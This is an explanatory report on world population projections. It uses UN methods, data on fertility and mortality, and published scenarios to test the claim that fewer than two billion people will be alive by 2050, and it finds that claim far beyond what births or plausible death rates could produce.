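# World Population Decline: Long-Run Projections and the Claim of Fewer Than Two Billion People by 2050

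## What a population projection is and what the two-billion claim says

A population projection is a calculation of how many people will be alive in some future year if births, deaths and migration follow stated assumptions. Planners use projections to work out what schools, pensions and housing a country will need, and the United Nations publishes them for every country up to 2100. In the UN's current central projection, world population rises from about 8.3 billion in 2026 to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The claim examined here is that fewer than two billion people will be alive by about 2050.

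### The world in 2026

The world has 8.30 billion people in 2026, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, France's institute for demographic research. The table gives rates of 16.0 births and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people for the year, or roughly 133 million births and 64 million deaths. The 2025 figures are almost the same, at 132 million births and 63 million deaths, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a page that Our World in Data keeps up to date. In both years, births exceed deaths by about 69 million, so the population grows by a little over 0.8 per cent. Migration between countries does not change the world total.

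Nobody counts the world's people directly, so even the present total is partly a calculation. INED takes its figures from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), or WPP 2024, which gives estimates up to 2023 and projections for every later year. The UN Population Division, which produces WPP 2024, still listed it as its flagship report in October 2026. The Division drew on 1,910 censuses, 3,189 sample surveys and records of births and deaths from 169 countries, and it warns that many countries' data are late or incomplete. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), which uses the Bureau's own corrections to national data, gives a total of 8.2 billion for July 2026. That is 100 million below the UN figure, a difference about one sixtieth the size of the fall that the two-billion claim implies.

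### Fertility and replacement

The total fertility rate (TFR) is the average number of children a woman would have if she experienced a given year's birth rates at every age. No real woman does, because she reaches each age in a different year. Demographers calculate the TFR by adding up the birth rates of women of each age in a single year, which makes it quick to compute and easy to compare. When many women put off having children, the TFR falls for a while, even if they eventually have as many as their mothers did. INED's table gives a world TFR of 2.23 in 2026, with 3.89 in Africa and 1.41 in Europe. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2025) gives a world figure of about 5 for 1950.

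Replacement fertility is the TFR at which each generation just replaces itself. Two children per couple would seem to be enough, but what counts is daughters. The UK's statistics office, ONS, puts it in terms of generations: a woman replaces herself if she has one daughter who lives long enough to have a daughter in turn. Two things push the necessary number of births above two. Women bear slightly more boys than girls, and some girls die before they finish, or even reach, their childbearing years. Gietel-Basten and Scherbov (2019), in *Is half the world's population really below 'replacement-rate'?*, compute the level for each country with a formula that comes down to this:

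$$\text{replacement TFR} = \frac{1}{S \sum_x L(x)\, f(x)}$$

Here S is the share of babies who are girls, L(x) is the share of girls still alive at age x, and f(x) is the share of all childbearing that happens at that age. Suppose 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so that S is 0.488. If every girl survived, replacement would be 1 divided by 0.488, or 2.05. If 2 per cent of daughters die before the ages at which they would have had children, it rises to 2.09, the source of the familiar figure of 2.1 for rich countries. If 10 per cent die, it is 2.28.

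Gietel-Basten and Scherbov put global replacement fertility at 2.29 children per woman in 2010–15, down from 2.96 in 1950–55, with a range from 2.06 in Luxembourg and Macao to around 2.7 in Chad and Nigeria. India's total fertility rate in 2016 was 2.26, which is above the usual replacement figure of 2.1 but slightly below India's own replacement level of 2.28, so Indian women were already having slightly too few children to replace themselves.

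In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick wrote that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" for the first time, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a blog post about their paper. They put global replacement at about 2.20 children per woman. Bloom and colleagues use the conventional 2.1 and expect the world to fall below replacement only around 2050. The dates differ by a quarter-century partly because the two groups disagree about how many babies women are having, and partly because they use different thresholds.

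### Life expectancy, the death rate and momentum

Life expectancy at birth is the average number of years a newborn would live if death rates at each age stayed the same. For the world, it is 73.8 years in 2026. Like the TFR, it describes one year's conditions rather than any actual person's life, so it falls immediately when death rates rise. The United Nations found that it fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, then recovered.

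The crude death rate is the year's deaths divided by the population. The Population Reference Bureau's *Glossary of Demographic Terms* expresses it per 1,000 people. The world's rate is 7.7, which means that about 0.8 per cent of people die each year. The rate is crude because it takes no account of age. Europe's rate is 11.4 and Africa's is 7.5, although Europeans can expect to live 15 years longer. Europe's is higher because 21 per cent of its population is 65 or over, compared with 4 per cent of Africa's.

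Age structure also explains why a population can keep growing after its fertility has fallen to replacement, which demographers call population momentum. Decades of high fertility produce large young generations, and even if each couple in them has only two children, births outnumber deaths in the smaller, older generations. There are now nearly 2.0 billion women between 15 and 49, and the United Nations projects about 2.2 billion by the late 2050s. It attributes 79 per cent of the world's growth to 2054, around 1.4 billion people, to momentum.

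*The time to decline*, a paper on populations below replacement, shows how long the effect can mask low fertility. In 2010–15 European women were having only 0.76 surviving daughters each, and East Asian women 0.70. Yet only Germany, Japan and some countries in southern and eastern Europe had more deaths than births, and the fastest natural decline, in Bulgaria, was 0.57 per cent a year. The effect eventually reverses, because a population that has had few children for a long time has few young women and keeps shrinking for decades even if their fertility recovers.

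News reports can easily misstate projections. Aris (2026) opened *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* by saying that the world's population would shrink "from here". Further down, the article gives the two economists' projection, in which the population keeps growing until it peaks at about 9 billion around 2056.

### Projection, forecast and scenario

The usual way to project a population is the cohort-component method. Demographers take the number of people of each age and sex today, carry each group forward a year, subtract the deaths they expect at that age, add births according to the number of women of childbearing age, and adjust for migration. They then repeat these steps for each later year. The arithmetic is uncontroversial, and the only judgement is in choosing the birth, death and migration rates.

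Demographers treat a population projection as conditional. *An Overview of Population Projections* (Vanella, Deschermeier and Wilke, 2020) describes it as an if-then statement: if fertility, mortality and migration follow a given course, the population will develop in a given way. A forecast is a projection that the forecaster presents as what will probably happen. A scenario is a projection whose assumptions are chosen to explore a possibility, with no probability attached. For example, a demographer might ask what would happen if a country's total fertility rate (TFR) returned to 2.1 tomorrow, without believing that it will. Bloom and colleagues cite scenarios for 2050 that range from 8.9 billion people with a TFR of 1.61 to more than 10 billion with a TFR of 2.59.

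Statistical offices often warn readers not to treat projections as forecasts. INSEE, France's statistical office, says in *Population projection* that its projections "are not forecasts", and Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) describes the United Nations figures as "projections, not predictions". The distinction is less clear for the UN, because its staff attach probabilities to their results, such as an 80 per cent chance that world population will peak before 2100, and giving the odds of an outcome is forecasting. The warnings achieve little, as the American demographer Nathan Keyfitz observed in the 1970s in a line that Vanella and colleagues quote: "A demographer makes a projection, and his reader uses it as a forecast."

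In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) projected what would happen if fertility in every country gradually moved after 2100 towards one common level and stayed there. With a TFR of 1.2, which is East Asia's today, the world would have fewer than one billion people after 2340. They wrote that their scenarios are "not predictions for the future". A headline such as "Humanity to shrink to one billion by 2340" would keep the number and date but drop the fertility assumption, turning the projection into a forecast that the researchers did not make. Some of the same researchers came close to doing this when they wrote for a general audience. *After the Spike*, an extract in Literary Hub from the book by Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, describes the age of a populous world as "about to be over".

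Population projections do not predict catastrophes, which limits what they can show about the two-billion claim. United Nations staff note that pandemics, wars and natural disasters can change population trends in ways that are hard to predict, and INSEE gives a similar caution about epidemics. A projected peak of 10.3 billion is therefore good evidence about where ordinary births and deaths are leading, but poor evidence about whether a catastrophe will interrupt that trend.

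### The claim and its near relations

The claim is that fewer than two billion people will be alive in about 2050. The population would have to fall by at least 6.3 billion from today's total, or 76 per cent, in 24 years. Deaths would have to exceed births by an average of some 260 million a year, whereas births now exceed deaths by 69 million a year. At a steady rate, the population would shrink by 5.8 per cent a year. The steepest national declines that Bloom and colleagues expect over the coming quarter century, in Moldova and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, are 0.9 per cent a year.

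The last time the world had fewer than two billion people is only just within living memory. *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (Chamie, 2026), by a former director of the UN Population Division, dates the first billion to 1804 and the second to about 1927. The claim therefore implies undoing a century of growth in less than a quarter of that time.

Three other statements sound like this one, and evidence for them is easily mistaken for evidence for it. One is that the world may return to two billion people in some later century, which is a credible scenario. Spears and colleagues describe futures of lasting low fertility in which the population stays above two billion for about 400 years in total. Counting from 1927, that period would end in the early 2300s, not by 2050.

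Some ecologists have argued, from estimates of carrying capacity, that two billion would be a good size for the human population. Carrying capacity is the number of people the Earth could support indefinitely under given assumptions about consumption and technology. Their claim is a judgement about what would be desirable, so someone can hold it while expecting ten billion people in 2060.

British actuaries, among others, have estimated that climate change could kill billions of people in a worst case. This kind of statement comes closest to the two-billion claim because it concerns mass death and can have a date near 2050. But a worst-case scenario has no probability unless someone supplies one, and billions of deaths would not necessarily mean only two billion survivors. If a disaster killed four billion of the people alive today, more than four billion would remain, over twice the number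 in the claim.

### Kinds of evidence

The world's population could in principle fall below two billion by 2050 through too few births or too many deaths, and each possibility needs different evidence. Everyone who will be 24 or older in 2050 is already alive, and death rates by age show roughly how many of them to expect, whatever happens to fertility. Projections also estimate future births. The United Nations does this by extending past trends, while other research groups build in schooling, contraception and expert opinion. Comparing those projections with registered births can help show whether they are already too high. Projections to 2300 show when low fertility alone could reduce the population to two billion, and older projections show how far off demographers have been over a quarter of a century. The evidence on mass death includes the tolls of past epidemics, famines and wars,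 computer models in which population collapses as resources run short or pollution builds up, and expert judgement. It also includes some widely quoted figures that are not based on any model.

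## What the people already alive imply for 2050

About two-thirds of the people the United Nations expects to be living in 2050 are already alive. Demographers can therefore work out the smallest 2050 population that low fertility alone could produce, without predicting births.

### How the cohort-component method works

A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, such as everyone born in 2010. The United Nations has used the cohort-component method to project countries' populations since 1963. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, which also project the world's population, use the same method, according to the UN's summary report. Differences between their results and the UN's come mostly from the rates they use.

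In its methodology report, the United Nations (2024) starts from a simple identity:

$$P(t+1) = P(t) + B - D + NM$$

P(t) is the population at the start of a year, B and D are the year's births and deaths, and NM is immigrants minus emigrants. For the world as a whole, NM is zero. UN demographers apply the identity to each sex and each single year of age in 237 countries and areas. One yearly step goes as follows:

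1. Multiply the number of people at each age by the share who will survive the year, and move the survivors up one age.
2. Multiply the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate at that age, and add up the results to get the year's births.
3. Divide the births into boys and girls, subtract the babies who die before the year ends, and enter the rest at age zero.
4. Add immigrants and subtract emigrants at each age.

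The population that results is the starting point for the next year.

UN staff also apply the same arithmetic to the past. They start with each country's population by age and sex in 1950, carry it forward to the next census, and compare the two. Where the figures differ, they revise their estimates of births, deaths and migration and recalculate. Censuses often miss people, so for some age groups they also check vaccination records, school enrolment or voter registration. This process produces the estimate of today's age structure, from which every projection to 2050 starts.

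For a date 25 years away, the yearly steps collapse into one formula for the world:

$$P_{2050} = \sum_{x} P_{2025}(x)\, S(x) \;+\; \sum_{t} B(t)\, s(t)$$

P₂₀₂₅(x) is the number of people aged x in mid-2025, and S(x) is their survival ratio, the share of them who will still be alive 25 years later. B(t) is the number of births in year t, counting from mid-2025, and s(t) is the share of those babies who will be alive in mid-2050. The sum over ages gives the number of people who will be 25 or older in mid-2050, and the sum over births gives the number who will be younger.

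*How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) gives UN figures for young people that can be used to calculate a cohort's survival ratio, the share of its members still alive after a given period. In 2015 the world had 696 million children under five. In 2020, when the same children were aged five to nine, there were 691 million, so their five-year survival ratio was 691 divided by 696, or 0.993. The UN puts the cohort at 687 million in 2025 and 685 million in 2030, when its members will be 15 to 19. These figures imply that 16 in every 1,000 die over the fifteen years.

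The births term works the same way. The UN expects about 132.5 million births in 2026, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which would make 662 million over five years at that rate. Liu's figures include 645 million children under five in 2030 and 638 million people aged 20 to 24 in 2050, so about 96 per cent of the babies born between 2025 and 2030 should reach their early twenties.

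### The population if nobody had another child

If no baby were born anywhere after mid-2025, the 2050 population would consist only of people aged 25 or older. The UN's medium projection in effect already gives the size of this group, because it breaks down the 2050 population by age.

Liu's table has 3.251 billion people under 25 in mid-2050. GeoRank, a statistics website, gives a total population of 9.67 billion for that year, and the Population Institute (2025), an American organisation that campaigns on population issues, gives the UN figure as 9.6 billion. Subtracting the under-25s from either total leaves about 6.4 billion people aged 25 or over.

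The world had 8.23 billion people in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes (2025). If births stopped completely, the population would therefore fall by 1.8 billion, or 22 per cent, in 25 years. That is an average of 72 million deaths a year, which is plausible for an ageing population in which about 64 million people now die each year. Most of the deaths would come at older ages. If 3 or 4 per cent of today's under-25s die before 2050, roughly in line with the cohort above, about a third of people now aged 25 or over would have to die by then for deaths to total 1.8 billion.

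The 6.4 billion figure leaves out the nearly 190 million babies born since mid-2025, most of whom will be alive in 2050 whatever happens to fertility from now on. It also relies on the UN's assumption that death rates will keep falling, with life expectancy rising from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. The UN attributes 19 per cent of the world's population growth to 2054 to this improvement, or about 0.3 billion people. If death rates stopped falling, the figure without births would still be at least 6.1 billion.

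Even if no more children were born, 4.4 billion of the 6.4 billion people who would otherwise be alive in 2050 would have to die for the population to fall to two billion. That is more than two in three, and these deaths would be in addition to the 1.8 billion that the UN already expects among people now living. If births instead followed the UN's medium projection, the population would have to be 7.7 billion lower than projected.

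The death toll needed to bring the population below two billion by 2050 would also depend on when the disaster struck. Assuming no births, a disaster in 2049 would have to kill 4.4 billion people. A disaster today that killed people of all ages at equal rates would have to kill about 5.7 billion, because 1.2 billion of its victims would have died before 2050 anyway. One that killed mainly the old would have to kill even more, since few people now in their eighties will be alive in 2050.

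### The death rates the claim requires

The same requirement can be put as a yearly rate, which is easier to compare with ordinary mortality. The claim's steady fall of 5.8 per cent a year corresponds, with continuous compounding, to a rate of change of

$$r = \frac{\ln(2/8.3)}{24} = -0.059$$

or minus 5.9 per cent a year. For the world, the rate of change is the birth rate minus the crude death rate. The birth rate is now 1.6 per cent, so if it stayed there the crude death rate would have to be 1.6 plus 5.9, or 7.5 per cent. Today's is 0.77 per cent, about a tenth of that. With no births at all, the required rate would be 5.9 per cent, still nearly eight times today's.

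At a death rate of 7.5 per cent a year, about 620 million people would die in the first year, against 64 million now. The number would fall each year as the population shrank, but deaths over the 24 years would total about eight billion, of which 6.3 billion would account for the decline and 1.7 billion would offset births. The highest yearly figure in the UN's projections for this century is 122.9 million deaths, in 2100, when the population will be much older. The 7.5 per cent rate is also about four times the crude death rate in 1950, which was 1.9 per cent in the earliest year covered by StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*.

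At a constant death rate of 7.5 per cent a year, someone alive today could expect to live about 13 more years and would have a one-in-six chance of reaching 2050.

Each year without a catastrophe raises the death rate needed to reach two billion by 2050. The Population Institute gives the UN's projection for 2030 as nearly 8.5 billion. If the population reaches that level, it will have 20 years to fall to two billion, and at today's birth rate the crude death rate would have to average 8.8 per cent a year.

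### Bradshaw and Brook's scenarios

Bradshaw and Brook (2014), two ecologists then at the University of Adelaide, used a cohort model to simulate both kinds of change, fewer births and mass death. In *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, they wanted to know whether a smaller population could relieve pressure on nature soon enough to be useful.

Bradshaw and Brook used a Leslie matrix, a standard tool of population biology that puts a year's birth and survival rates in one table. The top row holds the birth rates of women at each age from 15 to 49, and the entries just below the diagonal hold the chance of surviving from each age to the next. Multiplying the matrix by a list of the number of women at each age gives the list for the following year. They did this 87 times to get from 2013 to 2100, tracking only women and then scaling up to include men. They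 treated the world as one population, without countries or migration.

One scenario keeps birth and death rates as they were in 2013, for comparison. Four others change births, with or without changes in ordinary mortality:

| Scenario | Population in 2050 (billions) | Population in 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth and death rates stay as in 2013, with a TFR of 2.37 | 9.23 | 10.42 |
| TFR falls to 2.0 by 2100, death rates halve | 9.30 | 10.35 |
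| TFR falls to 1.0 by 2100, death rates halve | just under 8.9 | about 7 |
| TFR falls to 1.0 by 2045 and stays there, death rates unchanged | 7.59 | 3.45 |
| No births from unintended pregnancies | 8.39 | 7.3 |

Bradshaw and Brook's harshest fertility scenario is a worldwide one-child policy that takes full effect by 2045. The population still peaks at 7.95 billion in 2037, and in 2050 it is nearly four times the claimed maximum of two billion. The scenario starts the fall in fertility in 2013, so the same policy begun now would have even less effect by 2050.

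Bradshaw and Brook underestimated how much ending unintended births would reduce the 2050 population. To estimate the share of births that better contraception could prevent, they divided 33 million unplanned births by 208 million pregnancies and got 15.8 per cent. They then reduced births by that percentage, although there are far fewer births than pregnancies. With some 130 to 135 million births a year, the share should be about a quarter. Scaling up their result accordingly would lower the 2050 figure to around 7.9 billion, which is still close to the present population.

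The other four scenarios start from 2013 birth rates and raise mortality. In one, climate change disrupts food supplies and child death rates double by 2100. In another, about 500 million people die over five years from 2056, the same share of the population that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza killed together. Both scenarios result in a population of between 9.9 and 10.4 billion in 2100. A pandemic or war that kills two billion people from 2056 leaves 8.4 billion in 2100, and one that kills six billion between 2041 and 2045 leaves 5.1 billion.

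Bradshaw and Brook found that these disasters changed the population in 2100 strikingly little, but that result depends heavily on what they assumed would happen next. They assumed fertility would double after each mass death, an exaggerated version of the 1950s baby boom, then drift back to its 2013 level by the end of the century. Doubling a TFR of 2.37 gives 4.7 children per woman, well above Africa's present 3.9. They assumed mortality would double too, but the extra births outweigh the extra deaths. If survivors had children at the rates now common in Europe or East Asia, the population would not recover.

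For 2050 the rebound matters much less. Only the disaster with six billion deaths happens before then, and it strikes a population of roughly nine billion, leaving about three billion survivors. The most extreme catastrophe in the paper, chosen as an upper limit, therefore leaves about a billion more people than the claim allows. Bradshaw and Brook entered each death toll by hand and left out any link between population size and death rates, such as a carrying capacity, so the model could not have produced such a disaster by itself. Their results show what a given toll would do to the population but don't indicate how likely it is.

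They also ran the slower one-child scenario past 2100 and found that the population would not fall to two billion until 2153. In the faster scenario, it would reach two billion around 2120 if it kept shrinking at a similar pace.

### The published replies

Two letters in the same journal criticised the paper in 2015. O'Neill, Jiang and Gerland (2015) wrote *Plausible reductions in future population growth and implications for the environment*; Patrick Gerland leads the team that prepares the UN Population Division's projections. In the other letter, O'Sullivan argued that the paper had underestimated the potential for stabilising the population. Bradshaw and Brook (2015) set out and answered the objections in *Reply to O'Neill et al. and O'Sullivan*.

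The most serious objection, from O'Neill and colleagues, was that the model "treats all people in the world as identical". Places with high fertility make up a growing share of the world's population, which raises the average birth rate even if no country's rate changes. A model with one average for the whole world misses this shift. When Bradshaw and Brook projected 14 world regions separately at constant rates, the regional totals for 2100 added up to about 14.5 billion, against 10.4 billion in their pooled model.

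In reply, they said that they had weighted their averages by each region's population, and that treating a country like Nigeria separately would give an implausible two billion Nigerians by 2100. Neither argument quite works. The weights are fixed at each region's share of the population in 2013, so they miss later changes in those shares. The Nigerian figure comes from holding the country's growth rate constant for 87 years, which the UN avoids by projecting each country separately and letting its fertility fall. Correcting for the changing mix of regions while keeping the other assumptions would raise the projected population in 2050, which counts against the claim of fewer than two billion.

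The critics also doubted the mortality assumptions. Bradshaw and Brook had assumed that death rates would halve at all ages by 2100, and O'Neill and colleagues thought that applying the same reduction to children and adults would inflate growth. When Bradshaw and Brook reran the scenario with adult death rates falling by only a quarter, the population in 2100 came to 9.79 billion instead of 10.35 billion. They took this as proof that the critics were wrong. The difference of more than half a billion people is not trivial, but it is small compared with the effect of a one-child policy, which was their main point.

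A third complaint was that the scenarios were arbitrary and left out intermediate cases. Bradshaw and Brook answered that they had tested a fall to two children per woman by 2020, which gave 0.78 billion fewer people in 2050 than constant rates did. They dismissed a scenario of 1.5 children as "practically irrelevant", arguing that even a one-child policy would not make humanity's use of the environment sustainable by 2100. For anyone interested in population size, the 1.5-child scenario was the one most worth having, though they may be right about sustainability. According to the UN figures on StatisticsTimes, the world's total fertility rate fell from 2.54 in 2015 to 2.24 in 2025. That fall of 0.03 a year is about twice as fast as in the slower one-child scenario, which Bradshaw and Brook called draconian, and about 70 per cent as fast as in the harsher one.

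### How far fertility can move the 2050 total

Faster falls in fertility will certainly lower the 2050 population. The size of the effect is easy to estimate, because nearly every woman who will give birth before 2050 is already alive, and a girl born in mid-2025 will be only 25. With the number of mothers almost fixed, births over the period rise and fall roughly in proportion to the TFR. The UN expects the TFR to drift down from 2.25 in 2024 to 2.1 by the late 2040s, so its average over the period will be a little under 2.2. Scaling the UN's 3.25 billion under-25s gives the following totals:

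| Fertility from mid-2025 onwards | Under-25s in 2050 (billions) | Total in 2050 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| UN medium projection | 3.25 | 9.7 |
| Half a child fewer per woman | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Half as many births | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Every country at South Korea's 2024 level | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| No births | 0 | 6.4 |

These are approximations, but the second row matches the 8.9 billion that Bloom and colleagues cite for a TFR of 1.61. The South Korean row uses a TFR of 0.75, slightly above the country's 2024 rate, which was among the lowest in the world. For the whole world to match it, the average woman would need to have about a third as many children as she does now, starting immediately, even in countries such as Niger and Chad, where the average is still above four. Even then, the population in 2050 would be only about 0.8 billion below today's.

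Most of the effect of low fertility comes after mid-century, once population momentum has run out. In the harsher one-child scenario, the population falls by less than half a billion between its peak in 2037 and 2050, and then by more than four billion over the next fifty years. The UN projects the same delay for countries that already have very low fertility. It expects China's population to fall 14 per cent, from 1.42 billion in 2024 to 1.22 billion in 2054, and then to 0.64 billion by 2100. It expects South Korea's to fall 16 per cent, from 52 million in 2024 to 43 million in 2054, and then to 22 million by 2100.

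## United Nations projections from past trends

The cohort-component method requires birth, death and migration rates for every future year. The United Nations projects these rates with statistical models fitted to each country's past data. It has published 28 editions of the results since 1951, recently about every two years. The projections in World Population Prospects 2024 start from 1 January 2024. Even its lowest alternative scenario has 8.9 billion people in 2050.

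### The data behind the starting point

The United Nations used 1,910 censuses, some of them old. It had a census or population register from 2019 or later for 114 of the 237 countries and areas, which are home to 54 per cent of the world's people. For 23 others, the latest count was from before 2009. Birth data are more recent. All but 40 countries had collected some in 2019 or later, although only 35 had full fertility figures for 2023. Death records are the weakest of the data. In 2020, registers that captured at least 90 per cent of a country's deaths covered 35 per cent of deaths worldwide. As of March 2024, such registers covered only 1 per cent of the deaths of 2023.

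Sources for the same country often disagree because they have different errors. A survey may ask women to recall births from ten years ago, while a register may miss home births. UN staff estimate and correct for the typical error of each kind of source, taking account of how far back women had to remember and what share of births a register captured. They ignore registers that capture fewer than 60 per cent of births, and treat those that have captured at least 98 per cent since 1950 as unbiased. For 117 countries with too few death records to calculate death rates by age, they fitted model life tables, which are standard patterns of mortality by age, to the available information on deaths among children and adults.

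Errors in national population figures could not account for a difference of billions. If every country's figure were wrong by 2 per cent in the same direction, the world total would be wrong by about 160 million.

### How the fertility model works

UN demographers divide each country's fertility history into three phases. In phase I, women have large families and the TFR has not begun to fall. Phase II is the transition from large families to small ones. In phase III, fertility is low and fluctuates. Every country has left phase I, so the United Nations models only phases II and III.

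A country enters phase III once its average total fertility rate over five-year periods has fallen below 2 and then risen twice in a row. By 2023, 39 countries and areas had done so. South Korea, which has one of the world's lowest fertility rates, had not, so UN staff still classify it as in transition.

In phase II, the model predicts how fast fertility will fall from how high it is. Declines have usually been fastest soon after they began, slower at intermediate levels and slower still near replacement. A double-logistic curve, which is the difference between two S-shaped curves, reproduces that pattern. In simplified notation:

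$$g(f) = \frac{d}{1+e^{-k_1(f-m_1)}} - \frac{d}{1+e^{-k_2(f-m_2)}}, \qquad m_1 < m_2$$

Here f is the current TFR and g(f) is the fall to expect over the next year. The number d sets the fastest possible yearly fall. Declines get under way at a TFR of around m₂ and fade out around m₁, and the two k values set how abruptly that happens. Next year's TFR is then

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - g(f_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

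where ε is a random disturbance. Suppose a country has a TFR of 4.5 and its curve gives a fall of 0.1. Its expected TFR next year is 4.4, and the disturbance puts each simulated path a little above or below that.

Estimating the curve is easy for a country like Bangladesh, which has been through most of its fertility decline, but Niger and Chad have only a few years of decline to estimate from. UN demographers therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates all the countries' curves together and treats each as a variation on a worldwide pattern. The longer a country's record, the more its curve depends on its own data rather than on the experience of other countries. Because the model is Bayesian, it produces many plausible curves rather than a single best one. The UN generates 250,000 of them and uses a sample to simulate 2,000 possible TFR paths for each country.

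Phase III has a different equation:

$$f_{t+1} = \mu + \rho\,(f_t - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

The TFR drifts towards a long-run level μ, which differs between countries. A number between 0 and 1, ρ, sets how slowly it gets there. If ρ were 0.98, a country would close half the gap in about 34 years. UN staff estimate μ from the country's own history and from the other countries in phase III. Across the 39 countries, the projected average TFR in 2100 is 1.62 children per woman, with a 95 per cent range of 1.33 to 1.85. Until the 2010 edition, UN staff assumed that every country would end up at 1.85.

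They also prevent any simulated TFR from falling below 0.5. If every country had dropped to that level in mid-2025, the world would have about 7.2 billion people in 2050, by the scaling used earlier for births. The fertility model therefore cannot produce a world of two billion by mid-century, even if every random disturbance lowered fertility.

### Life expectancy and migration

UN staff project women's life expectancy with another double-logistic curve, which describes yearly gains. Gains are slow at first, speed up as clean water, vaccines and better nutrition reduce child deaths, and slow again once most deaths occur in old age. At the highest life expectancies, the curve levels off at a gain of about 0.125 years per year. The UN took that figure from the rise in the oldest recorded age at death among women in countries such as Sweden and Norway, which has been about 1.25 years per decade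 since around 1970. For men, UN staff simulate the gap between the sexes and subtract it from women's life expectancy.

The curve gives a gain at every level of life expectancy, so the model projects a fall only when the random disturbance outweighs that gain. UN staff thought the resulting life expectancies were too high for 56 countries and too low for 24, so they narrowed the model's settings using the record of the best performers in each region. The projections therefore contain more judgement than their statistical form suggests.

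WPP 2024 is the first edition to give probabilities for migration. The migration equation resembles the one for phase III, with each country's net migration rate drifting towards a long-run average. UN staff simulated 2,000 paths for each country, then adjusted them so that arrivals and departures cancel out across the world every year. For 32 countries they replaced the model's long-run rate with one of their own. They write that long-range migration assumptions are "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect", but such errors hardly affect the projected world total.

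### From simulated paths to a prediction interval

The UN's software projects each country's population from 2024 to 2100 by applying the cohort-component method to one simulated path each for fertility, life expectancy and migration. It does this 2,000 times for each country and adds up the countries within each run, which gives 2,000 possible world totals for every year. The median is the middle total. The 95 per cent prediction interval excludes the lowest 50 and highest 50 totals, and the 80 per cent interval excludes the lowest 200 and highest 200.

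The width of the prediction interval for world population depends on whether forecast errors in different countries tend to go in the same direction. If Nigeria's simulated fertility is too high while Ethiopia's is too low, the errors partly cancel in the world total. UN demographers therefore correlate the simulated fertility paths of countries that share a border, a region or a former colonial ruler. They add no such correlation for life expectancy.

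The medium projection is a separate, single run that uses the average of the simulated fertility and life-expectancy paths and the median of the migration paths.

### The medium projection

In the medium projection, the world passes 10 billion people by 2061, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive rights and the UN's 2024 population projections* (2024), from a British group that campaigns for a smaller population. The United Nations puts the peak at 10.29 billion in 2084, followed by a slight decline to 10.19 billion in 2100. Behind that nearly flat line are three groups of countries on very different paths:

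| Countries by date of peak | 2024 (billions) | 2054 (billions) | 2100 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 that peaked by 2024, such as China and Japan | 2.27 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| 48 due to peak between 2025 and 2054, such as Brazil and Iran | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 126 still growing in 2054, such as India and Nigeria | 5.04 | 6.97 | 8.30 |
| World | 8.13 | 9.80 | 10.19 |

The world's population in 2100 is between 9.0 and 11.4 billion in 95 per cent of the simulations. The range is much narrower at mid-century because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. For the 126 growing countries, the 95 per cent interval in 2054 is 6.7 to 7.3 billion. With the other two groups at their medium values, the world total would be roughly 9.5 to 10.1 billion. The growing countries alone would have more than three times the claimed world maximum of two billion.

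The world's population peaks before 2100 in 80 per cent of the UN's simulations, probably after the mid-2060s. In its 2013 projections, the UN had put the chance of a peak this century at about 30 per cent. John Wilmoth, who heads the UN Population Division, called this "a major change", according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). The main reasons for the change were lower fertility than expected in large countries, above all China, and slightly faster fertility declines than expected in some African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda. Fertility fell more slowly than expected in other countries, such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

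The jump from 30 to 80 per cent came from a fairly small revision. Over the same decade, the UN lowered its medium projection for 2100 by 700 million, or 6 per cent. The projected curve is almost flat at the end of the century, so a small downward shift is enough to move the peak from after 2100 to before it. The 2019 edition projected that the population would still be growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, according to Our World in Data, and WPP 2024 moved the peak two years earlier. Tom Cassidy, a mathematician at Bucknell University, told the Associated Press that separate research he co-wrote also found that a peak before 2100 was likely.

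Probabilities that can change this much in ten years depend heavily on the data and model used at the time, which is a reason for caution about the date of the peak. This matters much less for the 2050 projection, which a 6 per cent revision would change by about 0.6 billion people.

### The alternative scenarios

Besides the simulations, UN staff publish 13 single-path scenarios, also called variants, to show how much each assumption matters. The medium projection is one of them.

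| Variant | Fertility assumption | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Half a child per woman below the medium path from 2034, or a TFR of 1.61 in 2050 | 8.9 in 2050 |
| Medium | TFR drifts from 2.25 in 2024 to 2.1 by the late 2040s | 9.7 in 2050 |
| High | Half a child above the medium path from 2034, or a TFR of 2.59 in 2050 | More than 10 in 2050 |
| Constant fertility | Every country keeps its 2024 TFR | Roughly 10 in 2050 |
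| Momentum | Every country moves to replacement fertility in 2024 | About 9.5 in 2054 |

The low and high variants set fertility below and above the medium variant by a quarter of a child per woman in 2024–28, 0.4 in 2029–33 and half a child after that. Bloom and colleagues cite the resulting population totals. The low variant is already well below the 95 per cent range because it lowers fertility in every country at once and keeps it low, whereas in the simulations fertility is low in some countries and high in others.

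Yet the low variant leaves 6.9 billion more people in 2050 than the claim allows, nearly four and a half times the claimed maximum.

The constant-fertility total is an estimate. The 126 growing countries averaged 2.72 children per woman in 2024, and in the medium projection their average falls below replacement by the late 2060s. Without that decline, the world would have roughly 0.3 billion more people in 2050. Holding fertility constant therefore raises the world total, even though it also prevents any recovery in countries with very low fertility.

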